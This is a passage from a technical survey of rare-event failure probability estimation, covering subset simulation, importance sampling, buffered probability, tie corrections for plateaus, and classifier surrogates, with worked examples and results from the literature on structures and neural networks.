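The same rule applies to averaging g over normal input noise with standard deviation σ, much as Suh and colleagues did with control parameters. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) averages a function with a jump in this way, and the result stays close to the original away from the jump. However, averaging a flag of +1 and −1 moves the failure surface to the points where half of the perturbed runs fail. At the ten-input corner with σ = 0.2, this raises β from 4 to 4.95.

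Averaging over perturbed runs removes a plateau only if some of those runs land outside it. If the limit state is a pass/fail flag, with β = 3 and σ = 0.5, a run perturbed from the origin fails about once in a billion attempts.

Another option, which needs only one run per point, is to replace the failure indicator (1 for failures, 0 for safe runs) with the smooth function Φ(−g/σ). This function tends to the indicator as σ shrinks, but its average is still not P. If the failure region is a half-space at distance β from the origin and g has slope 1, the average is Φ(−β/√(1 + σ²)). At β = 4 this is 1.4 times P for σ = 0.2 and 5.5 times P for σ = 0.5. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* uses a one-sided version that equals 1 for every failure and falls to 0 inside the safe set, so its average can only overestimate P.

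Sequential importance sampling uses the smooth indicator for steering. As Papaioannou, Straub and Papadimitriou, in *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability*, describe it, the method draws samples from a series of densities proportional to

Φ(−g(u)/σ) · φ(u).

When σ is very large, the factor Φ(−g/σ) is almost constant, so the samples follow the original distribution. Each stage lowers σ and weights every sample by the ratio of the new factor to the old one. The method chooses σ so that the spread of these weights relative to their mean matches a fixed target (1.5 in the tests). It then redraws samples in proportion to their weights and moves them with short Markov chains. The product of the average weights from all stages estimates C, the mean of Φ(−g/σ) under the original distribution.

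At the last stage, the estimate of P is C times the average of

(1 if g ≤ 0, otherwise 0) / Φ(−g/σ).

Since Φ(−g/σ) is at least ½ whenever g ≤ 0, each failure contributes between 1 and 2. The true indicator corrects for the smoothing, so σ need not reach zero. Because the method sets each σ using the same samples it weights, a small bias can remain, though it shrinks as the number of samples grows.

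Papaioannou and colleagues compared the method with subset simulation, using 1,000 samples per stage and 500 repetitions. The table gives the relative standard deviation of the estimates.

| Test | Subset simulation | One move per chain | Ten moves | Ten moves after discarding five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curved surface, P = 0.0042 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Four failure regions, P = 0.0022 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

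With ten moves, the two methods are about equally precise for the same number of runs. Discarding the first five moves improves precision but takes extra runs. A later journal article, *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2016), adds a second Markov chain method for problems with a small or moderate number of inputs.

The improved cross-entropy method also uses Φ(−g/σ), but fits a density with a known formula at each stage instead of running Markov chains. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* that the standard cross-entropy method fits its density only to the 1% to 10% of samples closest to failure, while the smooth indicator lets every sample contribute to the fit. The final estimate uses the true indicator and the exact density ratio,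 so it is unbiased if the analyst fixes the density before drawing the final samples.

Uribe and colleagues also use gradients of the smooth indicator to find the few important input directions, and fit the density only in those. On a learned system, misleading gradients could cause the method to omit an important direction. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its variance might be very large.

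Smoothing the indicator does not smooth g. If g is a binary flag, Φ(−g/σ) takes only two values, so every safe sample gets the same weight however close it is to failing. The analyst first needs to replace the flag with a graded margin that measures how close each sample is to failing.

Smoothing also doesn't correct a g that falls towards the wrong region. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* reports 100 runs of the sequential method on the piecewise linear function that Kanjilal and Bect used to test their cones. The estimates formed two groups, depending on whether the samples had reached the main region. A second function rises between the origin and the design point before falling again, so samples are very unlikely to reach the design point.

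*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) samples failures of autonomous systems with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method guided by gradients. It smooths the gradients for safe runs and uses several chains to reach different kinds of failure. In all the paper's experiments, this took fewer samples and covered more of the input space than methods without gradients.

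### Buffered failure probability

Another option is to keep g and compute a different probability. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On Buffered Failure Probability in Design and Optimization of Structures*, studied designs that an optimiser adjusts automatically, where even a smooth g can give a β with a kink. In one of their examples, a system fails outside an ellipse with half-axes x and 1, where x is the design variable, so β equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1.

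The buffered failure probability is P(g ≤ y), where y is the threshold at which the runs with g ≤ y have an average score of zero. It includes all the failures, plus enough of the lowest-scoring successes to raise the average to zero. If g is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the failure probability is 0.16, the threshold is 0.70 and the buffered probability is 0.38.

Rearranging a formula of Rockafellar and Royset gives a version without a conditional average:

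buffered probability = the minimum over a ≥ 0 of E[max(0, 1 − a·g)].

For every a, the quantity inside the average is never negative and is at least 1 when g ≤ 0, so the buffered probability is at least P. It also changes more gradually than a count of failures, because a run that barely fails contributes almost the same as one that barely passes.

Severe failures raise the buffered probability. Rockafellar and Royset compare two designs that both fail with probability 4.29 × 10⁻⁴. In one design, the strength has a limited range and can never fall far short of the load, so the buffered probability is 9.65 × 10⁻⁴. In the other, the strength is normally distributed, which allows much larger shortfalls and raises the buffered probability to 1.13 × 10⁻³.

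Broccardo and Royset's *Beyond the Design Point* gives a closed form for the buffered probability of a half-space with a linear g. The probability is Φ(−b), where the buffered reliability index b solves φ(b)/Φ(−b) = β. For β = 4, b is 3.76 and the buffered probability is 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 2.7 times the failure probability, so estimating it by plain Monte Carlo still takes a very large number of runs.

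The buffered probability depends on the values of g as well as on the failure set. Replacing g with 10g leaves it unchanged, but replacing g with g³ generally does not. If g is only a pass/fail flag, the result is arbitrary. The formula gives 2P when safe runs score +1 and failures −1, but 11P when failures score −10. The gap in metres is also a poor choice for the car because it can't fall below zero, so a light touch and a collision at full speed both score −0.5. Subtracting the impact speed from g in runs with contact would separate them, but the analyst would then have to decide how many metres of gap count the same as one metre per second of impact speed.

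## Subset simulation with flat regions, jumps or misleading slopes

When gradients are useless and the analyst has no good sampling centre, the analyst usually turns to subset simulation, which needs only values of g. It breaks a rare failure into more common steps. For the car, the analyst could estimate how often the gap falls below 5 metres, then how often it falls below 3 metres in those runs, and so on down to half a metre. The product of these fractions estimates P. Au and Beck introduced the method to reliability analysis in 2001.

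### The algorithm

The thresholds come from the scores themselves:

1. Draw N inputs from the standard normal distribution and compute g for each.
2. Set the threshold b₁ so that a fraction ρ of the scores, usually 10%, lie at or below it.
3. Starting from the inputs with those scores, use Markov chains to generate N inputs from the original distribution restricted to g ≤ b₁.
4. Set b₂ from the new scores in the same way, and continue until a threshold would be zero or less. Use zero instead, and count the fraction q of samples that fail.

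After m positive thresholds, the estimate is ρᵐ·q.

In step 3, a chain at u proposes a move to

v = (u + s·w)/√(1 + s²),

where w is a fresh standard normal draw and s sets the step size. If u is standard normal, so is v. The chain moves to v if g(v) is at or below the current threshold, and otherwise stays at u.

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six stages. If the samples within each stage were independent, the relative variance of the estimate would be about 6 × 0.9/(0.1·N) = 54/N. Reducing the error to 10% would then take 5,400 samples per stage, about 30,000 runs in all, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo. Real chains produce correlated samples, so the actual number is higher.

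The algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so replacing g with 10g or g³ doesn't affect the result. Kinks don't matter, and jumps are harmless if g falls towards the failures on both sides. In the earlier jump example, with g = 5 − 0.5u below u = 3 and g = −1 from u = 3 onwards, HL–RF stepped out to u = 10. Subset simulation moves its samples to u ≥ 1.28 and then to u ≥ 2.33, where 13.5% of them fail. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.00135, which is correct.

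### A steep slope towards the wrong region

Ranking by score works only if lower scores lead to the failures that matter. Breitung constructed a function for which they don't, and Kanjilal and Bect later used it to test their cones. It is g = min(g₁, g₂), with

g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ for u₁ ≤ 3.5, and 4 − u₁ for u₁ > 3.5,

g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ for u₂ ≤ 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ for u₂ > 2.

The system fails if u₁ ≥ 4, which has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or if u₂ ≥ 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The first region therefore holds 99% of the failure probability. But near the origin g₂ falls ten times as fast as g₁, and g₁ becomes steep only just before failure.

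The exact thresholds for ρ = 0.1 show where the trouble arises:

| Probability of g ≤ b | Threshold b | Inputs that qualify | Share in the direction of the main region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.685 | u₁ ≥ 1.65 or u₂ ≥ 1.61 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 0.267 | u₁ ≥ 3.73 or u₂ ≥ 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.189 | u₁ ≥ 3.81 or u₂ ≥ 3.11 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.111 | u₁ ≥ 3.89 or u₂ ≥ 3.89 | 50% |
| 0.000032 | 0 | u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5 | 99% |

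Breitung used 500 samples per stage and kept 50. At the second threshold, an average of about 0.5 of the 50 kept samples lie in the direction of the main region. If none do, the later chains are very unlikely to reach that region, and the estimate is about Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 111 times too low. If one does, it makes up 2% of the kept samples instead of the average 1%, so the final estimate is about twice the true value. This is why the average of Kanjilal and Bect's repeated estimates was almost exactly right while their typical error was a factor of 78.

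Which failure region the samples end up in depends on how the scores in different directions compare, and the failure set doesn't determine that. For Breitung's other system, which fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4, subset simulation gives about the right answer with g = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂). Doubling the second score sent HL–RF to the wrong point, but subset simulation would still keep about 7 of its 50 samples on the correct side.

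Breitung instead replaces the second score with a logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5, which is zero at the same place but almost flat near the origin. He reports an estimate of Φ(−5) rather than Φ(−4). But his formula needs rescaling to produce this result. The curve never exceeds 0.5, so it is below 5 − u₁ for nearly all inputs and leads the samples to the correct region. Multiplying the curve by 10 produces the effect he describes.

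Missing a failure region does not always make the estimate inaccurate. For g = 15 − |u₁u₂|, which has four failure points equally near the origin, subset simulation found all four in only 9 of Breitung's 50 runs, and he expected it to underestimate P. But Kanjilal and Bect tested almost the same function and found no underestimation.

### Whether more samples help

With 4,000 samples per stage instead of 500, about four would survive the second threshold on average, and Kanjilal and Bect's typical error fell to a factor of 5.1. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 survivors, which means 105,000 samples per stage and nearly 500,000 runs, compared with 3.1 million for plain Monte Carlo. If g led straight to the main region, about 17,500 runs would be enough.

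Breitung accepts that more samples would solve each of his examples, but argues that someone can always construct a harder one, until subset simulation takes as much effort as plain Monte Carlo. For instance, if g₁ stayed at 3 until u₁ = 4 and then dropped below zero, a sample on that side could pass the early thresholds only if it was already in the failure region. His more practical objection is that the analyst can't tell from the output when more samples are needed.

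Repeating the whole calculation can reveal a missed region. If one run in seven keeps the main region, ten repeats have a 79% chance of including at least one estimate about 100 times larger than the others. An analyst should investigate such an estimate rather than discard it as an outlier. Even when no region is missed, the estimates are skewed. Breitung ran the method 500 times on the smooth function g = β²/2 − u₁u₂ and found that the logarithms of the estimates, but not the estimates themselves, were close to normally distributed. Confidence intervals should therefore use the logarithms.

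### Other methods on Breitung's examples

Other ways of exploring the space do better on the piecewise linear function. In *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding*, Wagner, Marelli and colleagues (2021) fit polynomials to g and estimate P from the fit. They start with one polynomial for the whole space, then split the space into boxes and add a correction in each. To decide where to split, they refit the polynomials 500 times to resampled data and choose the box that contributes most to the uncertainty in P. If the estimate has barely changed for three steps, they split the most probable box instead, in case it contains failures that every fit has missed.

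Most of their 50 repeats also underestimated P at first, but the method later returned to the main region. The median repeat took 400 runs. One repeat they describe in detail gave 3.16 × 10⁻⁵ after 480 runs, against an exact value of 3.20 × 10⁻⁵. This is far better than subset simulation, but the function suits the method because its kinks and failure surfaces are parallel to the axes, like the sides of the boxes. The method's 95% interval was also too narrow to include the exact value. Here the error was only 1%, but Wagner and colleagues warn that P may be too low if the algorithm stops before it has found every failure region.

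Gerasimov and Vořechovský avoid misleading slopes by using only the pass-or-fail result of each run. Their method explores outwards from the origin in all directions, so it reaches distance 4 before distance 5.

*Asymptotic subset simulation* (Rashki, Faes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of subset simulation that also needs only pass-or-fail results. The method moves the failures closer to the origin by running the model at u/λ, instead of relaxing the threshold on g. With λ = 0.5, every input is twice as far from the origin, so failures are common. The stages then raise λ to 1. On the piecewise linear function, the first stage would count failures at u₁ ≥ 2 or u₂ ≥ 2.5, and 79% of them would lie in the main region.

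They tested this on another of Breitung's examples, a smooth function with several failure regions. The table gives their results.

| Method | Estimate of P | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000,000 |
| Standard subset simulation | 2.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 5,500 |
| Sequential importance sampling | 1.69 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| Subset simulation with scaled inputs | 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 7,321 |
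| The first few scaled stages, then extrapolation | 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,367 |

Scaling works if every failing input still fails when moved farther out. Rashki and colleagues note that isolated failure regions can violate this condition. A collision that occurs only at moderate walking speeds would create such a region.

### When most runs share one score

Plateaus cause a different problem, because the algorithm can't rank runs that have the same value of g. Suppose g is 1 minus the impact speed, and 99.9% of runs end without contact. In a batch of 1,000 runs, about 999 have g equal to 1 and one has a lower value. The lowest 10% are that run and 99 of the tied runs, so the first threshold is 1.

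If the program keeps every run with g ≤ 1, it keeps all of them. The next batch then has the same distribution as the first, so the next threshold is again 1 and the procedure stalls. A program that multiplied its estimate by 0.1 at every stage, without counting the runs it kept, would report ever smaller probabilities even though its samples were no closer to failure.

If the program keeps only runs with g < 1, it has one left on average, and none in 37% of cases. It stops or returns zero if none are left. If only one is left, every sample in the next stage is generated from that run.

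Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, worked out what ties do to the estimate. He studied a version of the method that lowers the score one step at a time. A walk starts with a random run, replaces it with a random run that has a lower score, and continues until it reaches a failure. If scores never tie, each step multiplies the probability of a still lower score by a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The number of steps before failure therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean −ln P. If N walks take M steps in total, the estimate is

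(1 − 1/N)ᴹ.

It is unbiased, with relative variance P^(−1/N) − 1.

Suppose many runs share the score d. Among runs scoring d or lower, let Δ be the share that score below d. The formula works only if a walk takes −ln Δ steps on average to get past d. If each new score must be strictly lower, the walk lands on d at most once and takes 1 − Δ steps there on average. If equal scores are allowed, it may land on d repeatedly and takes 1/Δ − 1 steps there on average.

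| Δ | Steps the formula requires | Strictly lower scores | Equal scores allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.396 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.53 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 999 |

Adding walks doesn't remove this error, so the estimate is inconsistent and converges to the wrong number. For the car, where Δ = 0.001, the strict version would overestimate P by a factor of 368, and the other version would underestimate it by more than 400 orders of magnitude.

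### Three corrections for ties

Walter's corrections require the program to store the scores from all N walks. Let rᵢ be the number of times the i-th distinct score appears. The three estimators are:

- **Strictly lower scores:** multiply the factors 1 − rᵢ/N.
- **Equal scores allowed:** multiply the factors (N − 1)/(N − 1 + rᵢ).
- **Random tie-breaking:** give each run a random number between 0 and 1, and count a tied run as a step only if its number is higher than that of the last run counted. The original formula then works, with its usual variance.

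All three are unbiased. Without ties, every rᵢ is 1 and they give the same answer, so the analyst doesn't need to know in advance whether g has plateaus.

Walter first tested them by estimating the probability that a particle drifting at random in two dimensions reaches one region before another. Each path's score was its greatest progress towards the first region. Because the simulation used a large time step, about 60% of paths went straight into the second region and had the same score. The true probability was 0.068 and Δ was 0.396. From the step counts above, the uncorrected formula would converge to 0.094 with strictly lower scores and 0.037 with equal scores allowed. Over 10,000 repeats with 300 walks each, all three corrected estimators averaged 0.068. The relative error of a single estimate was about 11% for the strict version and 10% for random tie-breaking.

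This test checked the formulas, not the efficiency of the whole method. Walter got exact samples below each score by simulating new paths until one qualified, which takes about as many runs as plain Monte Carlo.

The second test was a Boolean satisfiability problem, where the goal is to assign true or false to each variable so that every logical clause in a list is satisfied. It had 75 variables and 325 clauses. The score was the number of satisfied clauses, so it could take only whole-number values. A random assignment satisfies every clause with probability 5.98 × 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to about 2,260 solutions among 3.8 × 10²² assignments.

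With 1,000 walks and equal scores allowed, the corrected estimator had a relative standard deviation of about 0.18. A competing method with a continuous score designed for the problem had 0.33 with a similar number of samples, although the theoretical value was 0.12. Walter attributes the gap to imperfect Markov chain sampling, which his version reduced by reusing all earlier samples. Designing a smoother score is therefore not always worthwhile if the original already has many levels.

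### No direction inside a plateau

Correcting for ties makes the estimate consistent, but it doesn't guide the samples across a plateau. A walk that allows equal scores needs about 1,000 draws to cross the car's plateau. Estimating the crossing probability to within 10% takes 100 such walks, or 100,000 draws. The strict version needs only one draw per walk there, but it needs 100,000 walks. Plain Monte Carlo also takes 100,000 runs to estimate a probability of 0.001 with this precision, so neither version reduces the number of runs needed on the plateau.

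If g is only a pass-or-fail flag, Δ equals P and the whole calculation is plain Monte Carlo. Random tie-breaking doesn't change this, because the tied runs it selects are no closer to failure than the others. The analyst needs either a score that varies across the plateau, such as the smallest gap in runs without contact, or stages that don't depend on g, such as scaled inputs.

### Splitting on neural networks

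Neural network classifiers usually provide a suitable score, because the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit varies continuously. An early paper on such networks, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), used subset simulation to estimate how often random inputs violate a required property. Its first network had six inputs and predicted whether two cars would collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties supplied with the network could be violated.

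Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples per stage and moved each one 1,000 times. The method found violations of all 172 properties, while plain Monte Carlo with 10 billion samples missed eight. A typical calculation took 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. Its estimates also matched those from plain Monte Carlo where violations were common enough to count, including on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. The kinks in these ReLU networks evidently did little harm. But for the rarest violations, they had no independent estimate to compare with.

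They note that the theory requires a continuous distribution of scores. On a plateau, their algorithm would record a fraction of 1 at every stage. Its estimate would never fall to the level at which the program stops searching, so the algorithm would run forever.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test of whether P is below a chosen limit. The test keeps only a few samples and repeatedly replaces the one farthest from failure with a new one closer to failure. If at least one sample is still safe after a set number of replacements, the network passes. That number grows only logarithmically as the limit shrinks. With two samples and a 1% chance of wrongly passing a network, a limit of 10⁻³⁰ takes 167 replacements, each with a few dozen runs.

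With so few samples, the method is useful only as a test, because at P = 10⁻⁶ two samples give an estimate with a relative standard deviation of 32. The 1% guarantee also assumes that each replacement is a truly random draw from the better-scoring inputs.

Tit and colleagues checked their test on 225 combinations of network and property from ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The test passed all 107 combinations that an exact verifier had certified, but it also passed 9 that the verifier had rejected. They explain that violations in these 9 must have a probability below their limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, and report that ten repeats gave the same decisions. Their explanation may be right, but the repeats would also agree if the score led every run away from the same small failure region.

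On ImageNet classifiers, the test took between 1,000 and 1,600 runs per image on average, with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. A plateau, where nearly every input has the same score, would be dangerous because the program would replace tied samples with other tied samples until it reached the set number, then pass the network. This could happen if the score used rounded softmax probabilities instead of logits.

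### Several sampling densities at once

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) describes subset adaptive importance sampling (SAIS), which combines the thresholds of subset simulation with importance sampling from several normal densities. At each stage, the algorithm selects the best 10% of samples from each density separately, so that samples from one density don't displace those from the others. It then pools the selected samples to set a common threshold, assigns each sample to the density most likely to have produced it, and refits the densities. The final estimate combines all stages, with more weight on the later ones.

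The table compares relative errors with 200 samples per density at each stage. The first competitor is a form of subset simulation that uses a single density, and the second is a cross-entropy method with the same number of densities as SAIS. The last column gives the calculated error of plain Monte Carlo with as many runs as SAIS, about 12,000 in the first two tests and 30,000 in the third.

| Test with two inputs | P | Single density | Cross-entropy | SAIS | Plain Monte Carlo |
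|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three failure regions | 0.0035 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| Four failure regions | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.21 | 1.80 | 0.033 | 1.1 |
| Many scattered regions | 0.073 | 9.9 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.020 |

SAIS is by far the best method in the first two tests. In the third, failures are so common that plain Monte Carlo would be more accurate.

A fourth test used a half-space with up to 100 inputs and P = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. With 80 inputs, SAIS gave 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, the cross-entropy method 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ and the single density 5.6 × 10⁻¹². FORM is exact for a half-space, so the test shows that SAIS works with many inputs but not that it can handle a difficult surface.

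None of the four tests has a plateau or uses Breitung's functions. Selecting samples separately from each density should help against misleading slopes if some densities start near the main region. But Helal and Elvira still rank samples by g, so on a plateau the choice of the best 10% would be arbitrary.

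## Learning the failure boundary from pass-or-fail outcomes

Subset simulation needs a score that ranks the safe runs. If each run yields only a pass or a fail, the analyst can instead fit a classifier to the inputs and outcomes of past runs to learn where the failure surface lies, and use it to choose the next run. The fitted classifier is a surrogate that can quickly predict "safe" or "failed" for millions of sampled inputs without further runs of the real system.

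Jumps and plateaus cause no trouble, because the classifier never uses the value of g. What matters is how often it is wrong. If P̂ is the probability of the failures it predicts, then

P̂ = P + (probability of false alarms) − (probability of missed failures).

These errors have to be small compared with P. For P = 10⁻⁵, a surrogate that classifies every input as safe is right 99.999% of the time but useless, because it estimates P as zero. One that is wrong once in 10,000 inputs could give an estimate 11 times the true value. The runs therefore have to lie near the failure surface, and mostly near the parts of it closest to the origin.

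### Support vector machines

In 2008, Basudhar, Missoum and Harrison Sanchez proposed support vector machines for systems with jumps and separate failure regions. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two groups of points. For a flat boundary, the analyst labels each run yᵢ = 1 if it was safe and −1 if it failed, then finds the vector a and number b with the smallest ‖a‖ such that

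yᵢ(a·uᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every run.

The gap is 2/‖a‖ wide. For a curved boundary, the SVM uses the score

s(u) = b + Σ λᵢ yᵢ K(uᵢ, u),

where K measures how close two inputs are, for example exp(−‖uᵢ − u‖²/(2w²)) for some width w, and the fit chooses the weights λᵢ ≥ 0. Inputs with s(u) ≤ 0 count as failures. Runs far from the gap usually get a weight of zero.

Suppose a system with one input fails at u ≥ 3, and the closest runs on either side are a safe one at 2.5 and a failed one at 3.2. The SVM puts the boundary at 2.85 and gives P̂ = 0.0022, while the true P is 0.00135. The most useful next run is at 2.85, in the middle of the gap. That run is safe, so the boundary moves to 3.025 and the estimate is now 8% too low. With one input this is bisection, but the same rule works for a curved surface with several inputs.

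Far from all the runs, every K is close to zero, so s(u) is close to b. The sign of b then determines whether the whole unexplored space counts as safe or failed, although no run there supports either label.

Basudhar and Missoum later developed a probabilistic version that accounts for errors near the boundary. A common way to turn the score into a probability of failure is

p(u) = 1/(1 + exp(A·s(u) + B)),

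with A and B fitted to the runs. Their estimate of P is, by construction, at least as high as that of the ordinary SVM. An estimate has this property if, for example, it counts every predicted failure in full and adds p(u) for inputs just on the safe side. But this makes it conservative relative to the SVM, not relative to the truth. If the system also fails at u ≤ −3 and no run has been there, both versions may miss half of P.

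### Choosing the run that settles the most probability

Vořechovský's even simpler surrogate gives each input the outcome of the nearest run. The method chooses each new run from two sets of candidates. Exploration candidates lie on spheres around the origin, with radii chosen so that the probability outside is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. With n inputs, the sphere with probability p outside it has about n·ln(n/p) candidates. Once a run has failed, the method adds boundary candidates, which are inputs whose two nearest runs had different outcomes.

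The next run is the candidate with the largest value of

ψ = √(f(c)·f(s)) · lⁿ,

where c is the candidate, s is the nearest existing run, l is the distance between them and f is the standard normal density. Since lⁿ is proportional to the volume of the space around the candidate, ψ roughly measures how much probability the new run would classify.

For example, suppose there are two inputs and a boundary candidate lies 3.5 from the origin. If its nearest run is 3 from the origin and 0.5 from the candidate, ψ is 1.96 × 10⁻⁴. An exploration candidate 4.29 from the origin, whose nearest run is 3.72 from the origin and 2 from the candidate, has a slightly larger ψ of 2.01 × 10⁻⁴, so the method would explore next. As runs fill a region, the distance l from a candidate to its nearest run shrinks, which lowers ψ there and leads the method to sample elsewhere.

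The method estimates P by sampling points in a ring and using the surrogate to predict which ones fail. The inner radius is the distance to the nearest predicted failure, and the outer radius is large enough that the probability beyond it is negligible. The samples follow the normal distribution within the ring, so they all have the same weight. The estimate P̂ is the probability of the ring times the fraction of samples predicted to fail.

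In one test, the failure surface is a wavy circle with seven design points at distance 3. The ring from 3 to 5.2 contains 1.1% of the probability, and 23% of that is failure, so P = 0.00258. A million surrogate samples in the ring would estimate the surrogate's failure probability to within about 0.2%, not counting errors in the surrogate itself. After about 70 runs of the real system, the method had found all seven failure regions and its estimate was accurate. FORM used 33 runs, found one of the seven design points and estimated P as 0.00135.

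The method can treat a missing output as a third outcome. It then refines the boundary around the inputs that produce no output and estimates their probability separately, so the analyst can see how much the failure probability depends on counting them as failures.

Ignoring the values of g wastes information when g is smooth. On a standard test with four failure surfaces, the nearest-run surrogate gave stable estimates after about 80 runs, while an interpolation fitted to the values of g at the same points was almost exact with as few as 20 runs.

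### A truss that snaps through

Vořechovský also tested the method on a shallow timber truss with two bars that meet at a loaded joint. The load and the initial bend of one bar are random. A simulation follows the truss until it comes to rest, either with the joint about a metre above the supports or, after snapping through, about a metre below them. The score g is the final height of the joint, so it drops by almost two metres at the failure surface and changes little elsewhere.

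The true failure probability is 2.557 × 10⁻⁵. FORM with the derivative-free optimiser Cobyla stopped after 122 runs at a point 4.38 from the origin and estimated the probability as 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true value.

| Method | Runs of the truss model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FORM with Cobyla | 122 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nearest-run surrogate | About 100 | Close to the true value |
| Directional sampling | About 1,500 | Similar accuracy |
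| Importance sampling centred at the origin, standard deviation 3 | 5,000 | Similar accuracy |
| Subset simulation | More than about 10,000 | Fairly accurate |

Finding a nearer point would have corrected only part of the FORM error. The part of the failure surface that matters bends around the origin, roughly as a quarter of a circle with radius 4.26, so no single tangent plane can represent it. A half-space at that distance has a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 2.5 times too low. The region outside a quarter circle has a probability of ¼·exp(−4.26²/2) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to the true value.

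The truss example also shows why the surrogate should not interpolate g across a jump. A smooth interpolation fitted to the heights oscillated around the two-metre drop and predicted failure over most of the input space. It gave a failure probability of about 0.8, more than 30,000 times too high.

A misplaced design point can also mislead an analyst about which input matters. FORM assigns input i an importance of (uᵢ*/β)², and these values add up to 1. In another of Vořechovský's tests, a gradient search moves away from the nearest failure point and finds one at distance 5.26. At that point, FORM gives 99.4% of the importance to the second input. Vořechovský's alternative averages over all predicted failures, using the direction from each to the nearest safe points, and gives 99.4% to the first input. If the failure surface is a series of narrow waves, however, the nearest safe points lie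 mostly to the side, so the alternative gives most of the importance to the input that runs across the waves.

### Triangles and Gaussian processes

Gerasimov and Vořechovský replace the nearest-run rule with a mesh. The runs are the corners of triangles when there are two inputs, and of the corresponding higher-dimensional shapes when there are more. Each shape counts as failed if all its corners failed, safe if all are safe, and mixed otherwise. Everything outside the mesh is unexplored. The analyst gets a probability for each of these four categories and can see how much of the space is not yet classified as safe or failed. The method works best with no more than eight inputs.

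The first probability is a lower bound on P if the failure set is convex, because a triangle with three failing corners then fails everywhere. The sum of the failed, mixed and unexplored probabilities is an upper bound if the safe set is convex. Otherwise, a triangle with three safe corners can contain a pocket of failures.

Bayesian safety validation, which Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate. This model gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input, and the uncertainty is larger far from existing runs. The method chooses some runs to reduce uncertainty across the input space, some to refine the predicted boundary and some to sample the predicted failure region. It then estimates P by importance sampling and also reports the most likely failure. They tested it on systems including a neural network that detects runways for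 aircraft.

The uncertainty depends on an assumption about how quickly outcomes change between inputs. A common choice is to set the correlation between two inputs a distance d apart to exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. If a safe run is 2 units from an untested input, the correlation is 0.14 for ℓ = 1 and 0.80 for ℓ = 3. The outcome at that input can therefore seem almost unknown or nearly settled, depending on ℓ. Vořechovský notes that critics often object to relying on the analyst's choice, which the data rarely support well. Fitting ℓ to the runs doesn't solve the problem if they all come from regions where nothing unusual happens.

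### An upper bound from safe runs

Unlike these surrogates, the Deep-PrAE method in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) can guarantee that P is below a given value. The guarantee requires the failure set to have a property called orthogonal monotonicity. In the simplest case, all failures lie where every input is positive, and increasing any input of a failing run gives another failing run.

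Under this assumption, a single safe run proves that a whole box of inputs is safe. If (1.9, 8) is safe, so is every input with 0 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1.9 and 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ 8, because a failure anywhere in the box would imply a failure at (1.9, 8). Failures can occur only outside these boxes, so the probability that an input falls outside them is an upper bound on P.

The earlier system fails only when both inputs reach 2, with P = 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. Safe runs at (1.9, 8) and (8, 1.9) rule out all failures except those where both inputs exceed 1.9, apart from a negligible probability beyond 8. This gives an upper bound of Φ(−1.9)² = 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 1.6 times P. A failing run at (2.1, 2.1) implies failure wherever both inputs exceed 2.1, which gives a lower bound of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The bounds from these three well-placed runs are much closer to P than the FORM value of 0.0023, even though the design point is at a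 corner.

A slanted failure surface needs many boxes, and their edges form a staircase with many corners. Deep-PrAE smooths the staircase with a neural network, in two stages:

1. Collect runs with any method that produces both safe and failed outcomes, and train a ReLU network to predict failure. Then adjust the network's decision threshold until every input it calls safe lies inside the boxes.
2. Use integer programming to find the dominating points of the network's predicted failure set, and estimate the probability of that set by importance sampling around them.

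After the first stage, the predicted failures include everything outside the boxes, and therefore every real failure. A poorly trained network makes the bound looser but not wrong. The second stage needs no runs of the real system. Its estimate falls below (1 − ε)P with probability at most δ, where the analyst chooses ε and δ. The number of samples needed grows only as a power of ln(1/P).

### How loose the bound is

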